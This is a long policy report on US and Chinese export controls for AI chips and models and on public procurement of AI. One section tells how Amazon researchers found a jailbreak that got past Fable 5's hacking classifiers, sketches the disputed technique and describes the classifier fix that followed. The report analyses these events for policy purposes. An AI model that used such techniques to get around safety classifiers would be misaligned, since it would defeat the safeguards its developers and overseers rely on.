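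The threshold seems to leave room for ordinary business while blocking the largest training runs. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would need more than a year to do 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. BIS also adds together the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one big model but well for running finished models, since different data centres can answer different users.

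An operator that crosses the threshold later also needs a licence. Data centres that were already over it when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. BIS decides these applications case by case, so a Chinese company has a better chance of renting chips in Johor than of buying them there.

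In the rule, BIS says China could use this computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and for cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule exempts *commercial recommender systems*, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. That is reasonable for the software itself, but a customer could use the same chips to train a model, so the exemption depends on data-centre operators knowing what their customers are running. The exemption also lets data centres keep some large Chinese customers.

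The rule's other main change is to require a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the transactions. The table shows how the requirements apply to an order of 1,000 H200s.

| Buyer | Customers | Licence needed? |
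|---|---|---|
| American company in Johor | Malaysian firms | No, but the exporter must report |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Malaysian firms | Yes |
| Japanese company in Johor | Malaysian firms | Yes |
| Japanese company in Osaka | Japanese firms | No |
| American company in Johor | A Chinese firm that trains AI models on all 1,000 | Yes |
| American company in Johor | A Chinese online shop that uses them for recommendations | No, but the exporter must report |

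BIS also tightened a rule for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. These factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show this if the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement. A chip-design start-up in Singapore could therefore find it harder than an American rival to get its chips made.

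Finally, the rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. It also included a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face American import restrictions. A country that fails to police Nvidia's chips could then find it harder to sell unrelated goods in the United States.

The rule's timing invites suspicion about its motives. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, said the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Trump was also about to meet President Xi Jinping. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after revelations of an affair raised security concerns, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). BIS itself said that the Treasury and the National Security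 Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. These circumstances don't make renting chips to the Chinese military less dangerous, but they may explain why BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

### Checking where a chip is

A buyer can promise to keep its chips in Johor, Malaysia, and then resell them. Location checks would let the exporter test that promise remotely by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

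A server in Singapore can test whether a chip that should be in Johor is nearby by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal can have travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer in practice because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

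A fast reply to a location check is good evidence that a chip has not moved to China. A slow reply is weaker evidence that it has, because the network might be busy. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the lack of a reply would give the exporter a reason to send an inspector. Someone who extracted the chip's key could also make another machine answer in its place, though that should be difficult if Nvidia has protected the key well. Location checks do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips and using them remotely, because the chips stay where they are allowed to be.

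The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House of Representatives, would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location.

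Location checks would restrict trade less than a licence requirement for a whole country. If they worked, BIS could let any buyer in Malaysia import chips and investigate only those whose chips stopped responding. They have a commercial drawback, however. Proposals for such tracking helped prompt China's security review of the H20, and customers elsewhere may also dislike a chip that reports its location to its maker.

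### American buyers first, and a share for the government

The exemption for companies with American headquarters has some basis in security. BIS can demand an American company's records and prosecute its managers without asking another government for help. Such a company would also lose more if American suppliers cut it off.

The exemption covers every American company in the five countries and no Japanese or Malaysian one, regardless of how careful the company is. Hao Global was based in Texas, so an American address does not prove that a company is honest. BIS evidently trusts Japanese companies in Osaka, since they need no licence there, and it could have trusted the same companies in Johor. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company from any country outside the embargoed group could try to qualify by meeting security standards. BIS could exempt operators that meet the same published standards,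 wherever they are headquartered.

American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google are building data centres in Malaysia and have a practical advantage over their local rivals. The rivals now have to wait for a licence for each chip purchase, and the chips go out of date in the meantime.

The payments are even harder to justify as a security measure. Giving the US government a quarter of a chip's price does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese army. A charge might discourage some sales, but a lower cap would reduce them more reliably. The payments also give the government a financial interest in approving exports that it is supposed to police. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in China in one quarter of 2026, and 25% of that would be $600 million.

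The way the government collects the money casts doubt on another condition, that the chips be tested in the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence. In January 2026 Trump instead put a 25 per cent import tariff on chips like the H200, with exemptions for chips that stay in the country for purposes such as American data centres. The tariff applies to chips going from Taiwan to China only if they pass through the United States, which they do because BIS requires a laboratory with American headquarters to test them there. BIS explains why the laboratory must be independent, but not why an independent one in Taiwan would be worse at measuring a chip's speed.

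The idea of making chipmakers serve American buyers first goes back to the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have required them to offer their products to American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, while Microsoft, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported it. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence law, but the H200 rule has a similar condition about supplying American users and also bars exports that would delay an American order.

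The condition that chip sales to China must not delay orders from customers in the United States follows from BIS's stated aim of ensuring that China's computing power does not exceed that of the United States. If factories can make only so many chips, each one that goes to China leaves fewer for everyone else. The condition does not address diversion, because filling American orders first does not make a chip harder to smuggle. It also protects only customers in the United States, so Nvidia could delay an order from a hospital in Britain to supply Alibaba without breaking it.

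American politicians often treat protecting security and keeping America's lead in AI as one aim. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A government can reasonably want both, but the second aim has no natural limit, because almost any commercial advantage for an American firm could count towards a lead. China makes this point in its WTO complaint.

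### What the controls have done to Chinese chipmakers and other buyers

The controls both help and hinder Chinese chipmakers. When Nvidia cannot sell in China, its customers there turn to Chinese competitors such as Huawei, much as they would under a Chinese import ban. But the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can supply. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, analysts had estimated that Nvidia would sell about a million H20s in China in 2024.

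Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 because they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Chinese government's behaviour supports part of his argument. It rationed the H200 although far more were available, apparently to keep customers for domestic manufacturers. But it was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency before 2022, so the controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway. If Grunewald is right about how much computing power China gets from smuggled and rented chips, the controls were also never as tight as they looked on paper. The November 2026 rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to see its effect.

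For America's partners, the main harm has been uncertainty. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of chips could slow it down, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, says the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Some of the demand came from Chinese companies renting chips they could not buy, which BIS wants to stop. The rest comes from local and international customers, who will face delays even if every licence is approved.

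None of the governments that Ang quotes openly rejected the rule. Thailand's deputy commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a place where goods change hands on their way to China, and promised to look harder at data centres. Malaysia was checking whether chips had been re-exported, and Indonesia was asking its industry about the likely effects. A manager at Digital Realty, an American company with data centres in the region, noted that the rule was only interim. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). BIS could grant that by judging a data centre on its security and its customers, as it did in 2024, and no longer considering where its owner is headquartered.

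## Export controls on AI models

AI models are harder to control than chips. BIS can count Nvidia's chips and ask where each one went, but a developer can keep every copy of a model in the United States and still serve customers all over the world. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control such a service directly by telling the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, even just to ask them questions. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

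The US government had planned a narrower control on sending the weights of certain advanced models abroad, but BIS never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026. Export control specialist Chris McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk that the administration had declined to enforce that control and then introduced a different one.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic announced the first one in April 2026 but did not put it on the open market. Under its Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Foreign governments and companies wanted the same help. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that officials approved a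 list of 111 organisations, many overseas, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, was already pressing for emergency export controls.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new Mythos model. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check Fable 5's requests and replies and block those that look like hacking. They make mistakes because a programmer looking for security holes in her own software asks much the same questions as an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety.

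Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past these safeguards within days, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm both models were offline.

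The letter required a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States who was not a permanent resident. Anthropic would have needed permission to let a Canadian engineer in Ohio on a temporary visa use Fable 5, or to let its own foreign staff work on the repair. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that the many businesses that had built the model into their own software might also have to check the nationality of anyone whose requests reached it, even through an automated agent. The shutdown also affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

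### Two accounts of the same flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to reach Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable 5. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model, and the government acted "reluctantly". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an official blames the company for dismissing the warning. The article says that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full abilities.

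Anthropic denied almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

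Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Many weaker models found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the particular answers in the report did little harm. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because a technique that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the government left no public record of any tests that contradict it.

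Some officials may have had a different worry, Chinese access to Mythos. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the White House suspected that a group linked to China had got into the model. Such a group could use it for hacking, or copy it through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic said the government had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

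In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve such a letter. BIS normally consults other departments before it licenses a shipment of chips, so cutting off worldwide access to two models required less interagency review than a chip shipment normally does.

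Some observers suspected the order was revenge, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for limiting military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it vindicated the blacklisting. Sacks denied any connection. Later that month the government also restricted OpenAI, though by a request rather than an order.

### How the order ended

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick found that Anthropic had "appropriate safeguards" for Mythos 5 and lifted the licence requirement for about 100 listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The public version, Fable 5, remained unavailable.

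Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for an emergency order was weak.

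Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman).

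Anthropic's promises met the government's demands and got the restriction lifted, but the company had to negotiate to find out what those demands were. Its competitors made no such promises under the order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' nationality. If the government issues a similar order, Anthropic may be able to cut off only foreign users.

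### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, in which BIS privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without a published rule or public comment. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

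The letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not explain how Fable 5 would help any military intelligence service.

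Export law can apply inside the United States through *deemed exports*. If an American engineer in Ohio gives a Canadian colleague controlled technical plans, the law treats this as sending the plans to Canada. This applies only if the engineer *releases* the technology, which means revealing it. The legal question is what, if anything, Anthropic reveals when Fable 5 answers a prompt. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possible answers: the weights, the output and access to the model.

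The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on servers the developer controls, and users never see them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, including some the company might need to fix the jailbreak.

A model's answers reach the user, and some could be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working code for breaking into a power grid, that code might count as information necessary for developing or using an item that export law already covers. This is probably the government's best argument, but it justifies blocking dangerous answers, which the classifiers already try to do. It does not justify requiring Anthropic to have a licence for harmless uses, such as summarising a contract for a lawyer in Toronto. The letter also named no controlled item that the answers would help to make.

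The government's remaining argument is that access to a model is itself an export, but BIS's past decisions weaken it. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that distillation lets a rival extract a model's abilities through its answers, and Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to working out a program's source code, which people can read, from its object code, which computers run. An engineer can do this with much labor, but giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is still not a deemed export.

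Congress also seemed to think that existing law did not cover remote use, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to it. The chip rule of November 2026 avoided the problem by licensing the chips instead of the service.

Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access. It argued that no law the government could cite authorised the order, and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of such importance. The government lifted the order a week later.

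Anthropic did not sue. A model earns nothing while it is off the market during a lawsuit, and the company had more to gain from a quick deal than from a legal precedent. The next developer to receive such a letter will probably make the same choice, so the government may be able to use a legally doubtful power for years before a court rules on it.

### A voluntary review

Ten days before the Lutnick letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to create classified tests of how well models can hack. The head of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. According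 to the order, nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

A Just Security article on the order points out that the president could not have created a licensing system without a law to support it. The Fable episode still gave developers a reason to volunteer for the review. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it did not get approval for a broad launch until 8 July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the review.

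The agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. As of 13 October, the government had still not published it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same view.

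There is a good reason for secrecy, since hackers who knew exactly which tests the NSA ran would learn what it feared and perhaps how to do it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some details must stay classified, but notes that export rules have long published thresholds for encryption, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. A similar rule for AI could list the hacking abilities that trigger a review. Developers also don't know when the 30 days start, what happens when they end, how organisations get on the access list or how to appeal. A foreign bank that wants to search its own software for security holes faces the same uncertainty, and has less influence in Washington than an American bank.

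### Why nationality is a poor test of danger

Lutnick's order left Americans in the United States free to use Fable 5, but an American criminal could have used Amazon's jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal. The order as written would therefore have left part of the danger in place. By shutting the model off for everyone, Anthropic dealt with the flaw more completely than the order required.

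One argument for treating foreigners differently is that American police can arrest an American hacker, while a hostile government may protect a foreign one. Another is that the most capable attackers are often intelligence services. These arguments support a rule about China or Russia, as in the regulation the letter cited, or about particular organisations, but they are weak for a Canadian engineer in Ohio, whom American police can also arrest. Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, and a Chinese spy who could get round that block could probably also lie about nationality.

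The most likely reason for a nationality rule is that export law was the fastest tool available, and export law applies to foreign countries and foreign people. The government had no comparable power to order a domestic recall. A drug regulator, by contrast, withdraws a contaminated batch from every pharmacy, regardless of patients' nationality.

A milder remedy was available too, since the new classifier is what ended the dispute. It took more than two weeks, however, and a government that truly believed Fable 5 was handing out cyberweapons could not have left it on sale meanwhile. Everything therefore depends on how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has proposed a scale for this, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

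- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it unlocks
- how little skill an attacker needs
- how easily people can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, given Anthropic's evidence that weaker models gave the same answers. The two sides disagreed mainly on the second point. The officials behind the order believed the technique unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, while Anthropic said it worked only for narrow, routine tasks. Independent testers could have settled this by trying the technique on harder targets.

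*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a public agency that would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and then choose a fitting remedy, from a patch for a narrow flaw to an emergency restriction for an acute threat. The agency would have to publish written findings, which courts could review. The proposal depends on money and skilled staff, and CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 people.

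The order also treated similar products differently. If finding those flaws made a model dangerous, GPT-5.5 was dangerous too, yet foreigners could still use it. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

### China controls the copy

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that controls models in nearly the opposite way. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted* (2025) introduced the previous version. The draft adds 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine.

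China's additions to its export controls would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Companies would need a licence to export technologies such as the design of advanced stacked AI chips and voice recognition that identifies a speaker, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes a researcher who says that "core" large models fall in the prohibited group and "important" ones in the licensed group.

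A foreign customer could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the draft applies when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but excludes technology that is already public. The table compares the draft with the American order.

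| What the developer does | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a foreigner's questions over the internet | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Installs the model on servers abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed for restricted technology; prohibited technology may not leave |
| Has already published the weights | Did not arise, because Anthropic keeps its weights private | Outside the controls |

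Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. The rest of the draft depends on the final rules. The public could comment until 15 November. The final rules may differ from the draft, since Chinese officials discussed tighter limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies in July, including limits on overseas access to the most advanced models.

The Chinese approach raises fewer legal questions. Someone who installs a model abroad has clearly sent something there, and a developer can count installations more easily than it can check the nationality of millions of users. The approach also covers the exports that are hardest to reverse, because a developer can cut off a customer who misuses a remote service but cannot take back a copy of the model.

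The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to stop AI that writes malicious software from threatening critical infrastructure, but they would achieve this only in part. A foreign hacker could still rent a Chinese model by the hour, although the developer could watch for misuse. The bigger gap is open models, which Chinese companies publish for anyone to download. Nextgov reports that some were starting to show hacking abilities similar to those of the big American laboratories' models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the general point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. China has good reason to leave already published models alone, because no licence could bring them back. For future open-source exports, the draft offers only simplified licensing, which suggests that the ministry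 does not want to discourage them.

### Which sellers and buyers gain

The American order hurt Anthropic, an American company, which lost both its foreign and domestic customers for 18 days. The threat of another shutdown gives foreign buyers a reason to look elsewhere. Rasser warns that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that such limits could help Chinese developers win foreign sales. These are forecasts, and many other factors affect which model a company buys, but the order was a poor way to protect the American AI industry as a whole.

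It could still have helped Anthropic's American rivals, whose models stayed on sale. Rasser describes Amazon as a competitor whose private report set off the shutdown. But Amazon was also one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models were a concern. This makes it less likely that the aim was to single out Anthropic.

The partial release of 26 June favoured domestic buyers. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, which helps companies find security holes in their own software, while Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait. A government may fairly protect its own banks and power stations first. But hackers who break into a foreign supplier can often use it to reach American customers, so the delay also put American security at risk. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the whole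 episode hurt the defenders it was supposed to help and angered Europeans.

China's draft does more for domestic sellers. DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep selling access worldwide, while foreign rivals would find it harder to obtain the underlying technology. A Chinese trade professor told Global Times that the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technology, an industrial aim that has little to do with malicious software.

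The draft also promises simplified licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. Suppose a hospital in Brazil wants to use a Chinese model that contains restricted technology, but Brazil's government forbids sending patients' data overseas, so the hospital cannot use the model through a server in China. A Brazilian cloud company would need an ordinary licence to install the model, while a Chinese company with a data centre in São Paulo could use the simplified procedure. The difference has a security reason, since the Chinese company would keep control of the weights. But a Brazilian company that stored them just as securely would still face the slower procedure, and the hospital would probably choose the Chinese company.

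## Safety and ethics requirements in public purchasing

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys without a licensing rule or a product law. For example, an agency can require in its tender that software keep logs, and a supplier that doesn't want to provide them can sell to someone else. Many suppliers will adapt, because public purchases come to about 13 per cent of national income in OECD countries.

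Trade law also gives governments more freedom as buyers than as regulators. The main equal-treatment duties in GATT and GATS do not apply to what a government buys for its own use, and the TBT Agreement does not cover government purchasing specifications. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA) covers some of these purchases, but it binds only the roughly 50 of 166 WTO members that have joined it, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada. China has been negotiating to join since 2007.

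Even GPA members promise equal treatment only for the agencies, goods and services on their own lists, and only above a minimum value, usually a little under $200,000 for central government. In 2000 the United States lost a dispute over contracts for South Korea's Incheon airport because the airport's purchasing bodies were not on Korea's list. The American list omits several computing services, including "teleprocessing and timesharing", an old term for using someone else's computer remotely. A French company may therefore have a right to equal treatment if it sells an American agency a scanner with AI built in, but not if it sells access to a model on its own servers.

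Where the GPA applies, buyers may not require a bidder to have already won a contract from that country's government, or treat a local company worse because foreigners own it. A losing bidder can complain to a court or review body in the buyer's country, whereas only governments can start a WTO case. But the exceptions are wide. A government can depart from the rules to protect safety, health or public morals, on conditions like those in GATT's Article XX. It can also do what it considers necessary for purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". It need not show that there is a war or an emergency, so an army buying AI can choose almost freely.

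A buyer may also want to judge the supplier's conduct rather than its product. In 1996 Massachusetts made it much harder for companies doing business in Burma, then under military rule, to win state contracts. The EU and Japan complained at the WTO, but the case lapsed without a ruling after the US Supreme Court struck the law down on constitutional grounds in 2000. Nobody has settled how far the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement lets a government refuse a good AI product because it objects to the developer's politics or other customers.

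### From specification to audit

A public hospital group buying X-ray software could require every product to find a given share of tumours in images from the group's own scanners. It could also ask bidders for a certificate from an independent laboratory that has checked their security. The contract could require the winner to report serious errors, give notice before replacing the model, and get permission before training on patients' images. The group could also reserve the right to audit the supplier by inspecting its records and testing the software again.

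The deadline for getting a safety certificate matters a great deal to a foreign bidder. Suppose a certificate for software that reads X-rays costs €100,000 and a newcomer has a one-in-five chance of winning. If every bidder needs the certificate on the day of the bid, the newcomer must spend €100,000 for that chance, while the local company that won last time already has one. If only the winner needs it, before delivery, the newcomer pays for it only if it wins. Patients are equally safe under both rules, because the software isn't used until the supplier has the certificate.

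Contract clauses and audits suit AI better than a one-off check because models change after the sale. They work only if the hospital buying the system employs someone who understands its logs. A small hospital that copies the clauses into its contracts but never audits gets little protection, though honest suppliers still pay for the paperwork.

### Security, neutrality and American AI

American agencies normally need a security authorisation before they use a cloud service, and much of their AI comes through cloud services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the provider documents its defences against a government list of controls, more than 400 of them at the High level, and an independent assessor tests them. Once officials authorise the service, other agencies can rely on the same file, and the provider keeps reporting on its security. The requirements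 address a clear risk, and a foreign company that meets them can qualify. The hard part has been getting started, because a provider usually needed an agency to sponsor its application, which favoured firms that already had government customers. In 2025 officials began testing a route that needs no sponsor.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the contract terms. Every supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. Agencies can ask for more if their planned use calls for it, such as the results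 of testing the model with paired questions on political topics. A supplier that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can.

Two of the optional questions bear on trade. Agencies may ask about any training or development outside the United States, and about any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government. A developer might therefore have to report what it changed to comply with the EU AI Act or Californian law. OMB does not tell agencies how to use the answers. An agency could use them to look for censorship built in to satisfy Chinese law, which is a real risk, but it could also mark down a hiring tool because the developer had adjusted it to reduce bias against women, as the AI Act requires.

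The order defines the danger poorly. A benefits chatbot that gives false answers harms people, but officials of different parties will disagree about what counts as ideological dogma. Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets suppliers evaluate themselves and barely checks existing contracts. Self-evaluation keeps costs low for small and foreign suppliers, but the condition may change the models little as a result. The Department of Energy (2026) made the terms mandatory in its own purchasing that May. OMB's memo excludes national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

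The US government openly favors American AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. That law includes the WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), so a Japanese supplier should keep its rights on contracts the agreement covers. The preference did not need a safety justification, whereas the bans on DeepSeek on official devices rest on a claim about security.

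### European clauses and European owners

Public buyers in the EU can use model contract clauses for AI, which a network of officials and experts supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses developed from a set that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns the AI Act's requirements on risk, data, logs and human oversight into contractual obligations that the buyer can audit. A lighter version covers other systems, and both are voluntary. The Act's duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, but a city that buys such a tool now can use the clauses to get the same protection by contract. A supplier from Toronto can bid on the same terms as one from Berlin by accepting the clauses.

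The Commission went further in its own purchasing when it opened a €180 million tender for "sovereign" cloud services in October 2025. It scored bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty, with the supply chain counting for 20 per cent of the score, and security and exposure to foreign law for 10 per cent each. These weights suggest that the Commission wanted to support European industry as well as protect itself from hackers and foreign court orders.

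The ownership rules in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could conflict with the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), which bars buyers from treating a local company worse because it has foreign owners. The EU would need an exception to apply the rules to contracts that the agreement covers. An exception would be easy to justify for a defence ministry's files and much harder for a hospital's.

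The EU has also excluded foreign suppliers for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025 it barred Chinese companies from public contracts for medical devices worth more than €5 million, because China discriminated against European devices in its own purchasing. The ban applied regardless of the quality of a company's devices. China could not challenge it under the GPA because it is not a party to that agreement.

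### China's price advantage and approved lists

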